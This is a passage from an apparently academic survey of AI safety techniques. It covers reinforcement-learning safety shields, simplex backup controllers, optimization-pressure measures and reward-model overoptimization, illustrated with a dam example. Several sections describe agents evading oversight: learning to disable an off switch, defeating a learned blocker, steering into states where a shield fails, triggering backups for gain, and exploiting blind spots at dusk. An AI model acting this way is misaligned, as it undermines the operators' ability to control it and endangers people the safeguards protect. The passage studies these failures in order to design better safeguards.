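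Omitted variables remain a problem even if both numbers are small. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data reveal the relevant hazards. A predictor whose data contained nothing about the levee effect could approve the dam's schedule even if it had no incentive to mislead. But a predictor trained on a large share of human writing would probably have that information. The dam's engineers could then discover a variable missing from *M* by asking the predictor how many people will live on the floodplain after ten years of steady flows.

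The theorem also doesn't cover agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds points out that a simple loop can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best action and carrying that action out. Bengio and colleagues would use the Predictor as a guardrail in such a system. The Predictor estimates how much an output would raise the probability of a specified harm compared with withholding it, and the software blocks the output if the increase reaches a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing these estimates with partly independent checks.

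If the loop compares thousands of dam schedules by predicted revenue, it becomes another optimizer working inside a model. It gets no credit for attracting farmers the Predictor doesn't foresee, but it can favour schedules whose harm the Predictor underestimates. If the dam's owner keeps whichever version of the loop earned the most last year, real results influence the selection again, even though the Predictor's training never used them.

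## How safety shields change what reinforcement learning agents learn

A guardrail that blocks a system's outputs can also change the system itself, if that system is still learning. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy to earn more reward.

An agent that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. A *safety shield* is a verified component that blocks or replaces such actions during training, use or both. An agent trained with a shield doesn't experience the accidents the shield prevents. This affects how it behaves when the shield is absent and in situations the shield's rules don't cover.

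### Computing a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. They write the specification in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must hold now, at the next step or always. In one of their examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. In the model, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open.

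An algorithm treats this as a game between the controller and the environment and finds every state from which the controller can obey the specification forever, whatever the environment does within the model. The shield permits only actions that are sure to keep the game in those states. For example, it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The model can leave out the tank heater's energy use, which the agent is learning to reduce. The game has 602 states, and a desktop computer produced the shield in less than a second.

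A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or afterward, by correcting the chosen action only if it is unsafe.

### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shields by what they do to an unsafe action. *Masking* removes it from the agent's options. The action the agent picks is then the one that runs, so the learning update uses that action and its reward. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. With masking, its estimate for the next state should also count only the actions permitted there.

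*Replacement* swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action, which may be a random one or the choice of a fail-safe controller. *Projection* swaps it for the nearest safe action. If the dam may release at most 500 cubic metres per second and the AI proposes 900, projection releases 500. With both methods, the agent proposes one action and the environment experiences another, so designers have to decide what to record:

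| Update | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The proposal | What the executed action earned |
| Penalty | The proposal | What the executed action earned, minus a penalty for the intervention |
| Safe action | The executed action | What it earned |

Designers can also combine the penalty and safe-action updates.

Projection makes the naive update especially uninformative. Proposals of 600 and 900 both become 500 and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell that 600 was closer to acceptable. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Aliasing is more harmful when designers build the projection into the policy and calculate how small changes to the proposal would affect the reward. Changing 900 to 899 has no effect on the reward, so the calculation gives no direction for improvement.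 Adding a penalty proportional to the size of the correction restores that direction.

### A robot beside a pit

Suppose a robot in a grid world stands on a square with a pit to the east and its goal to the north. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and falling into the pit loses 100. Whenever the robot proposes east, the shield moves it north. The robot's estimates for both actions start at zero, and after each attempt it moves the recorded action's estimate halfway towards the recorded reward.

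With the naive update, a robot that happens to try east first arrives at the goal and raises its estimate for east to 5. Its estimate for north is still zero, so the robot proposes east again, and the estimate for east climbs towards 10. If the robot also explores, it will learn that north is worth 10 too, but that gives it no reason to prefer north. Once engineers remove the shield, the same policy can take the robot into the pit.

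With a penalty of 2 points for each intervention, the learned value of going east settles at 8 and that of going north at 10, so a robot that explores learns to go north by itself. In theory any penalty above zero ranks north above east, but in a real task noise can hide a small difference.

The safe-action update changes only the estimate for north, whichever way the robot proposed to go. This works here because north's estimate rises towards 10 while east's stays at zero. But if reaching the goal earned nothing and each move lost the robot a point, north's estimate would fall towards −1 and the robot would go on proposing east, whose estimate would still be zero.

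Krasowski and colleagues compared these updates on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a drone that moves in two dimensions. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times. No shielded agent broke a safety limit, while the unshielded agents still did after training had converged. On the drone task, replacement had a higher average reward than projection or masking. For both replacement and projection, the penalty update gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and outperformed the average unshielded agent. The safe-action update improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement, possibly because replacement actions differ more from what the agent's policy would have chosen.

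Penalizing agents for proposing unsafe actions doesn't always help. In one grid world that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, only one agent found the best route, and it trained without a penalty. It proposed three actions in order of preference, and the shield ran the first safe one. Agents that were penalized, or that proposed only one action at a time, found worse routes. Alshiekh and colleagues also warn that an agent trained with a penalty may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

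### Removing or adding a shield after training

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured what happens when a safety filter does not stay on. Their simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, within limits slightly tighter than the figure. The filter corrected any command that would have led to a violation, and the agent received a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The maximum score was 250.

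| Training | Score with the filter | Score with the filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The agent that performed best with the filter performed almost uselessly without it. Increasing the penalty tenfold removed most of this dependence with a loss of 3.4 points, although unfiltered scores at that weight still varied widely. Without the filter, every version broke the safety limits, even those that scored well, though this happened less often with higher penalties.

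In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents with four kinds of safety filter and several update rules, then tested them with and without the filter. They concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it.

Designers who want to remove a shield can do so gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent increasingly experiences the bad results of the actions it proposes. This is suitable for a simulator, or for a shield that forbids only actions with minor consequences, but not for a real dam, where the agent would have to cause some floods to learn from them.

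Adding a shield only after training can also lower performance. In the drone experiment, the agent trained without a filter dropped from 222.1 to 200.2 when one was added. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) likewise found that agents shielded during training outperformed agents shielded only afterwards. The policies of the latter could depend on actions that the shield then blocked. It therefore seems best to train and deploy with the same shield, and to accept that the policy may be unsafe without it.

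### Faster learning under a shield

Shields can also make learning faster. Alshiekh and colleagues' shielded water-tank agents found the best policy much sooner than unshielded ones. Their shielded car learned to drive around a block more quickly and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game *Seaquest*, shielding made no difference to the score. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter helped an agent controlling a drifting car learn faster and earn more reward, and it had to correct the agent less as training went on.

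One reason is that the agent wastes less time on crashes and on actions it will never be able to use. The benefit should therefore be larger when the reward encourages dangerous actions. Some shielded agents may also do well because the override is part of a good controller. *Learning When to Act* reports worse results on three control tasks with both the override and its penalty disabled. In one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the agent was supposed to lengthen the time between control signals, but the average fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds.

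Comparisons of this kind can easily overstate a shield's benefits. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe learning methods, they found that some had given only the safe agents easier starting positions or tuned only those agents' settings. After they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. The drone experiment has a milder version of the problem. Its filtered agents also began every training attempt in a state that the filter had certified, which by itself improved learning. The filtered agents reached 80 per cent of their final score in far fewer steps, but each step took about five times as long to compute.

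### Reaching the best safe policy

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not limit how well an agent can eventually perform, although many researchers have assumed that a shield must. A filter is perfect if it corrects every action that could take the system out of the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, and leaves every other action alone.

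The filter leaves a safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available to the agent. Every action that runs is one that a safe policy could have chosen, so no filtered policy can get more reward than the best safe policy. To the agent, the filtered environment is an ordinary learning problem, and any algorithm that converges on the best policy in ordinary problems of this type will do so here.

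The result requires training to start in a safe state, the environment's rules to stay the same, and the same filter to remain on during use. The learned policy may still depend completely on the filter, constantly proposing unsafe actions and being optimal only after the filter corrects them. The result also applies in the limit of unlimited training and gives no rate of learning. Markgraf and colleagues similarly prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same whether designers treat projection as part of the environment or part of the policy, although the two approaches differ in how easily an agent can learn.

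Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, each repeated five times. They could not compute a perfect filter for a system with more than 40 observed quantities, so they trained neural networks to approximate one. In one version, the filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. This version had no violations. A version that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety had some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. Final rewards with filtering matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods in both tasks.

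A filter that is safe but too cautious loses this guarantee. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stays at the side of the road forever.

### Probabilistic shields

If no action is completely safe, a shield can block actions whose risk is too high. The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks a limited number of steps ahead, because over unlimited time the probability of a violation is often 1. For each available action, it calculates the lowest probability of a violation that the agent could achieve after taking it. The shield always permits the safest action, and it permits any other action if that probability is at most the safest action's probability divided by δ, a number between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest available risk.

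A relative limit of this kind can let risk increase with each step. Suppose the safest action carries a 1 per cent risk and the agent picks one with 2 per cent. In the next state, the safest action may carry 2 per cent, so the shield permits 4 per cent. After four such choices the risk is 16 per cent, although every choice was within the limit. An agent that gets more reward by taking risks has a reason to do this. The paper also describes a fixed limit, with the shield falling back on the safest action when no action meets it. This prevents the repeated increases within the number of steps the shield looks ahead.

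Fixed limits also work well in small tests. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a slippery grid without sliding into lava. Shields with risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the agent further from the edge and led to high rewards early in training, with few violations. An unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but slid into the lava throughout training.

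*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a counterpart to the result for perfect filters. Its shield uses upper bounds on risk to keep the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below a limit. As these bounds approach the true values, the best shielded policy's reward approaches the highest reward possible within the limit, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. As with other risk budgets, the best policy may use all the risk the limit allows.

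Both approaches need a model of the environment's probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) instead learns to estimate future safety costs, and mixes a backup action into the agent's choices to keep the expected cost within a budget. If the estimate's error is Δ and future costs are discounted by a factor of γ per step, the policy may exceed its budget by up to γΔ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.001 allows an excess of about 0.1, so the guarantee is useful only once the estimate is very accurate.

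*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the limits of shields that check only one or a few steps ahead. Its method learns to estimate the probability that an entire *option*, a course of action lasting several steps, will finish safely. In simulated city navigation, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked single steps, and task performance was about the same.

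### The simplex design

In the *simplex* design, a learned controller runs as long as a monitor can certify its actions. If the predicted next state falls outside the safe set, a backup controller takes over. At the dam, the backup might be a fixed rule that lowers the reservoir to 97.84 metres without releasing more than the river can carry. Engineers have to verify the backup, the monitor and the safe set, but not the neural network that normally runs the gates. The backup is usually worse at the main task. Hamilton and colleagues found that simplex filters with a safe set defined in advance were the easiest for agents to learn with.

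A backup controller can end up in control most of the time. *Learning When to Act* tested a version in which the agent learned only the control signals, with the time between them fixed. On the pendulum task, the backup took control on 80.6 per cent of steps, and the result was little more than a conventional controller.

Triggering the backup on purpose gains the agent nothing if it could take the same action itself at the same cost, but it can gain if the backup's action costs less. Suppose the dam's objective subtracts £500 in wear for every gate movement the AI orders and nothing for movements by the backup. Whenever the backup would move the gate the AI wants moved, the AI saves £500 by proposing something unsafe. An intervention penalty above £500 would prevent this, and so would charging for all gate movements. The agent can also gain if the backup controls equipment that the agent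 can't, such as an emergency spillway.

### Steering around the shield

An agent may also earn more by moving to states where the shield blocks less. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether an agent learns to do this depends on its learning algorithm. If Q-learning records the executed action and every action still runs sometimes, it learns as though the overrides did not exist, so it has no incentive to avoid them. A version of Sarsa, a related algorithm, estimates future reward from the actions that run next, so it takes future overrides into account and can learn to avoid states where they would reduce its reward. Evolution strategies, which keep whichever policies earn the most in total, can favour any way of escaping an override, including a policy that merely looks acceptable to the overseer.

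Their experiments in small environments broadly agreed with this. When a supervisor could interrupt the agent through an off switch, the methods that took overrides into account tended to learn to disable the switch. But the methods that ignored overrides also failed to avoid a self-damaging substance that made their later actions random. If the update records the action the agent proposed instead of the one executed, the override becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning learns to work around it. The naive and penalty updates both record the proposed action, so the update that worked best in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark also gives the agent a reason to seek out states with fewer interventions.

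Such states can include ones where the shield's model has failed. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the controller has to win the game only if the environment behaves as the model allows. If the environment ever does something the model rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. An agent that could cause such an event would no longer be restricted by the shield, much as synthesized controllers can satisfy a specification by making its assumption fail. Adding a runtime monitor would make this design safer.

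An agent may also find inputs that a learned shield misjudges. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to defeat a neural network meant to block its dangerous actions.

### Learning what the shield omits

An agent can learn harmful behaviour without escaping its shield if the shield's specification is incomplete. Suppose the dam's shield blocks sudden releases whenever a camera shows anglers on the gravel banks. A sudden release earns £1,000, and the slow release that replaces a blocked one earns £400. In the daytime, the shield blocks 30 per cent of attempted sudden releases, so each attempt earns £820 on average. At dusk the anglers are still there, but the camera does not show them, so the shield blocks nothing and each attempt earns £1,000. The agent therefore learns to make sudden releases at dusk.

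An intervention penalty strengthens this incentive. At £200 per intervention, the daytime average falls to £760, and the advantage of dusk grows from £180 to £240. The penalty measures disagreement with the shield, which is a good proxy for danger only where the shield's specification and sensors are adequate. The incentive would be useful if it moved the releases to an hour when the banks were really empty, but the AI earns the same reward whether or not they are.

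In Oh and colleagues' theorem, "safe" means avoiding a listed set of failures. A perfect filter blocks nothing that is safe in this sense, so if the most profitable policy avoids the listed failures but strands fish or endangers unseen anglers, a successful learner will converge on it. A more cautious filter might block some of these policies by accident, but nobody could rely on that.

Falling intervention counts are therefore weak evidence that an agent has become safer. The dam's operators would see fewer blocked releases each week as the AI moved its releases to dusk. To find the gap in the shield's specification, they could compare the times of releases before and after training, and send someone to the river at the hours when the shield has stopped intervening.

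## Measuring optimization pressure

The harder an optimizer searches, the more likely it is to find a gap in a specification, a model or a shield. Engineers who want to limit the search need to measure it. The usual measures compare the AI's choices with a base distribution, such as the schedules that human operators would ordinarily run at the dam. An output *a* has probability π₀(*a*) under the base distribution, and the AI chooses it with probability π(*a*).

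### Bits, divergence and likelihood ratio

*Bits of selection* measure how high an outcome ranks on the objective, relative to a base distribution. An outcome in the top fraction *p* of that distribution has log₂(1/*p*) bits. Each additional bit halves *p*, so the top half is 1 bit and the top 1/64 is 6 bits.

*Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much the AI's whole pattern of choices differs from the base:

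KL = Σ π(*a*) log( π(*a*) / π₀(*a*) ), summed over every *a*

It is zero if the two patterns are the same. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The *largest likelihood ratio* is the highest value of π(*a*)/π₀(*a*) over all outputs *a*. A value of 64 means that some output is 64 times as likely as it was under the base, and no output's likelihood has grown by a larger factor.

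Suppose the dam's AI picks at random from the most profitable 1/64 of the operators' schedules. Each of these becomes 64 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is log₂ 64, or 6 bits.

A common alternative with language models is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws *n* outputs from the base and keeps the one with the highest score. Give each output a rank *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base that it beats. The best of *n* has a rank below *u* with probability *uⁿ*, so an output of rank *u* is *nuⁿ⁻¹* times as likely as under the base. This ratio is never more than *n*. Averaging its logarithm over the chosen outputs gives:

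KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 64 this is 3.17 nats, or 4.6 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had used it as if it were exact. It is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the *n* samples rarely include a repeat.

The table compares the two methods. Its last row uses the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, in which the 50 highest-scoring do serious harm, so a random draw is harmful 0.5 per cent of the time.

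| | Random draw from the top 1/64 | Best of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of selection | At least 6 | No minimum; 6.5 for the median outcome |
| KL divergence | 6 bits | 4.6 bits |
| Largest likelihood ratio | 64 | At most 64 |
| Chance of a harmful output | 32% | 27% |

Best-of-64 has the lower divergence because, more than a third of the time, none of its 64 samples is in the top 1/64.

### What each measure can bound

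A limit on the likelihood ratio also limits harm. If no output is more than *C* times as likely as under the base, then for any harm *h*(*a*) that is never negative:

Σ π(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ *C* × Σ π₀(*a*) *h*(*a*)

Expected harm is therefore at most *C* times its value under the base, even if nobody has listed the harm or knows how to measure it. The first method in the table reaches this limit, since 64 × 0.5 per cent is 32 per cent.

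A limit on KL divergence gives no such protection. Suppose a policy copies the dam's operators, except that one time in a thousand it runs a schedule that they would run one time in a billion. That schedule does £10 billion of damage. The policy's KL divergence from the operators is only about 0.02 bits, less than a two-hundredth of the figure for best-of-64, but its expected harm from that schedule is £10 million, compared with £10 for the operators. The likelihood ratio for the schedule is a million, and capping it at 64 would have limited the expected harm to £640.

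*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) places both measures in one family and shows that KL divergence is never more than the logarithm of the largest ratio. Capping the ratio therefore also caps KL divergence, but not the other way round.

KL divergence does limit how far a policy can shift quantities that rarely take extreme values. If a quantity is normally distributed under the base with standard deviation σ, a policy with a divergence of *K* nats can raise its average by at most σ√(2*K*). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives this from a general inequality. In this case, the inequality limits the rise to at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for every positive *t*, and setting *t* to √(2*K*)/σ gives the result. Best-of-64 has a divergence of 3.17 nats, for which the limit is 2.5 standard deviations, and it achieves about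 2.3.

A practical drawback of the likelihood ratio is that it multiplies over a long task. If each of the dam's 720 hourly decisions is at most 1.05 times as likely as under the base, the ratio for the whole schedule could still be as high as 1.05⁷²⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. For a similar reason, Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a good policy for writing long texts would have a uniformly bounded ratio.

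A compromise is to average the ratio over the AI's own choices. If a model of the objective has a typical (root-mean-square) error of ε on the base's outputs, and the average ratio is *C*, then its average error on the AI's choices is at most ε√*C*. For the draw from the top 1/64, *C* is 64, so the error can be eight times as large as on ordinary schedules. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a developer can't do much better by choosing outputs differently. For any method, there are cases where the result falls short of a comparison policy with average ratio *C* by at least a quarter of ε√*C*.

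### Verification as selection

Verification also selects among outputs. If a share *s* of the base's outputs would pass, and the AI keeps drawing from the base until one does, every passing output becomes 1/*s* times as likely as before. The KL divergence is log(1/*s*), even before the AI ranks any outputs by revenue. If 1 in 1,000 of the operators' schedules can be certified, verification alone contributes about 10 bits and a ratio of 1,000. Drawing from the most profitable 1/64 of the certified schedules brings the total to about 16 bits and the ratio to 64,000.

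This selection removes the harm that the specification covers. Its effect on other harm depends on what the passing outputs have in common. Suppose the verifier can prove that a schedule meets the flood limit only if the schedule releases very little water, and that 1 in 1,000 of the operators' schedules release that little. Suppose also that 1 in 2,000 of their schedules leave the river dry, and that all of those pass. Half of the certified schedules then kill the fish. This would happen even if the AI didn't care about revenue, and an operator who picked a certified schedule at random would do the same damage.

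Engineers can estimate *s* by running the verifier on a sample of ordinary schedules. If all 10,000 schedules in a sample fail, *s* is probably below 1 in 3,000. The operators' good record is then weak evidence about certified schedules.

Retrying increases this kind of pressure only up to a limit. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, only one of which is right. With more samples, the best-of-*n* answer is almost always right, but the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even though the usual formula for it grows without limit. A pass-or-fail test can raise the likelihood ratio to at most 1/*s*, however often the AI retries. This limit does not apply to an AI that uses the verifier's error messages to revise a rejected schedule, because the revisions can lead to schedules that the operators would almost never have produced.

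### Overoptimization curves

Much of the evidence on the effects of rising optimization pressure comes from language models. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then optimize the language model for the predicted preference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this fails. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized answers for a proxy's score, and scored the results with the gold model.

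The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-*n* sampling: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions held up in tests with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the curve turned down.

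The same experiments give a reason to distrust KL divergence as a general measure of optimization pressure. Reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, and also for the same damage. A policy can move away from the base model in ways that affect neither score, or it can make a small, targeted change that has a large effect. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods.

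Later work found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy on school mathematics problems improve and then decline as best-of-*n* drew more samples, and proved that best-of-*n* overoptimizes once *n* is large enough. They proposed a method that penalizes high likelihood ratios and does not get worse with more samples. Sriraman and Block reply that best-of-*n* is as good as any method if developers choose *n* well and judge answers by how often they beat the base model's answers. But they agree that a large *n* is dangerous, and their remedy also penalizes high ratios. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still describes this kind of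 training as prone to over-optimization because the reward is at best a proxy.

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data, but Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimization gains nothing, so each additional bit of pressure requires about twice as much data. They tested the dependence on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold range over which √log *M* grows by only 40 per cent. When the labels had no noise, √log *M* explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, plain log *M* fitted almost equally well, so the exact form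 of the rule is less certain than the slow growth.

In all these experiments, the researchers could see where the gold score peaked. The dam's operators have no gold score for the river, and their revenue figures would keep improving past the peak.

### Formal results on Goodhart's law

Whether a proxy fails under pressure depends largely on how often its errors are extreme. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as the true value plus an error. It proves that if the score is heavy-tailed under the base, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. The construction raises the probability of a score above some very high level *t* to *c*/*t*, which adds at least about *c* to the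 average. As *t* grows, the policy departs from the base less often, and because extreme scores are not exponentially rare under the base, the KL divergence shrinks to zero. If the extreme scores come from errors, the policy scores much higher than the base without being any better.

The result also holds without KL divergence. Suppose the AI picks at random among options whose score exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a much heavier tail, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the base's average. A normally distributed true value exceeds ten standard deviations about once in 10²³ draws, so if errors of that size occur once in a thousand, almost every option that scores that high does so because of an error. If the errors have a very light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the selected options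 instead keep getting better.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models overrated. A policy that used the best string 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats but would raise the average score by less than 0.03. The theorem therefore doesn't seem to apply to those models. Flood damage is a more worrying case, since one disaster can cause more damage than all the ordinary years together.

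Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. They classify what happens as the threshold on the proxy rises:

| Outcome | Proxy and goal under increasing selection |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | They stay correlated, and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
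| Weak | The goal's average stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal's average falls to its minimum |

Under this classification, the effect that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic is weak, because the goal only returns to its ordinary average. In the example of a strong effect, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small, so selecting for a high proxy score selects for low values of the goal.

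When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, with variances *v* and *w* and covariance *c*, the goal's average among options with a proxy score above *m* is roughly *m*(*v* + *c*)/(*v* + *w* + 2*c*) for large *m*. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes this average positive, so selecting harder on the proxy improves the goal. With *v* = 4, *w* = 1 and *c* = 0, the average rises by about 0.8 for each unit added to *m*. Without that assumption, the average can be negative, so light tails alone are not enough to make a proxy safe. With *v* = 1, *w* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, it falls by about 0.25 for each unit added to *m*. The dam could be like this if revenue varies a lot between schedules and mostly comes at the river's expense.

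### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to tell a highly capable AI about their preferences. A *consequentialist* objective scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, whereas one that understands the world perfectly and maximizes an arbitrary objective may make the world uninhabitable. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold between these two outcomes.

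Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that the AI's objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. *D* is the KL divergence between two coin tosses, one whose probability of success equals the threshold and one whose probability of success reflects how well an arbitrary objective does. *D* is large when good outcomes are rare. The factor 1/*p* arises because the designers can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they need to identify many acceptable ones.

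Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective achieves one in a million, and *p* is one in a billion. *D* is then about 9 bits, and the objective needs at least 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect far more in practice. For an AI that maintains software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that designers might need millions or billions of such descriptions. Developers already train on much more than a gigabyte of data, although much of it has nothing to do with what people value. Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether the requirement is prohibitive.

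The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. But a person who knows that flooding one street is bad can infer that flooding the next street is bad too. A second version lets the AI generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, which still leaves out most of what a general principle can do. A safety specification would supply some of the required information. If it rules out certain outcomes, designers could give those outcomes a very low score, and the specification's bits would count towards the total.

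Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The AI maximizes λ times its objective minus the KL divergence from a harmless base policy, so λ sets the optimization pressure. If the harmless policies are not all equally good, then however few bits the designers provide, some objective and some positive λ give a better result than the base policy. For a system like the dam's AI, the theorem supports limited optimization in principle, but it doesn't provide a way to find that λ or the size of the improvement.

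### Short strategies

Bits of selection are also related to the length of a strategy's description. A *quantilizer*, a design by Jessica Taylor that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2015), draws at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution, which caps the likelihood ratio at 1/*q*. Suppose the base consists of random computer programs, so that a strategy with an *n*-bit description has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ, or *n* bits of selection, must then do about as well as an optimizer that finds the best *n*-bit strategy.

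Conversely, an optimizer limited to descriptions slightly longer than *n* bits can match the quantilizer. A list of pseudo-random draws from the base will usually contain a strategy from the top 2⁻ⁿ within roughly the first 2ⁿ entries, and giving its place in the list takes about *n* bits. Both halves of the argument hold to within a constant number of bits, which depends on the programming language.

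If this is right, limiting selection to 300 bits is no safer than letting a perfect optimizer choose any 300-bit plan, and a disastrous plan can be as short as "open every gate and leave it open". The argument is strong when the base is random programs, but weaker when it is human behaviour, because operators almost never open every gate for a month, however easy that is to describe.

### The choice of base distribution

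The main objection to all these measures is that they depend on the base, which people have to choose. Suppose one policy always runs a steady flow and another always releases water in two daily bursts. The operators of this dam ran the steady schedule a quarter of the time and the bursts once in 1,024 months of simulated practice. At another dam, built to supply power at peak times, these frequencies were reversed.

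| Base distribution | Always steady | Always two bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of this dam | 2 bits, ratio 4 | 10 bits, ratio 1,024 |
| Operators of the peak-power dam | 10 bits, ratio 1,024 | 2 bits, ratio 4 |

The bursts are the product of heavy optimization when measured against the first base, and the steady flow is when measured against the second. Engineers can't calculate which base is right, because KL divergence and the likelihood ratio only measure distance from the base they supply.

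A base is useful for safety when people already know how much harm it does, because the bound on expected harm is a multiple of that harm. This favours the operators of this dam as the base. The peak-power dam may have an excellent safety record only because nobody fishes below it, and its schedules could be deadly on a river with anglers.

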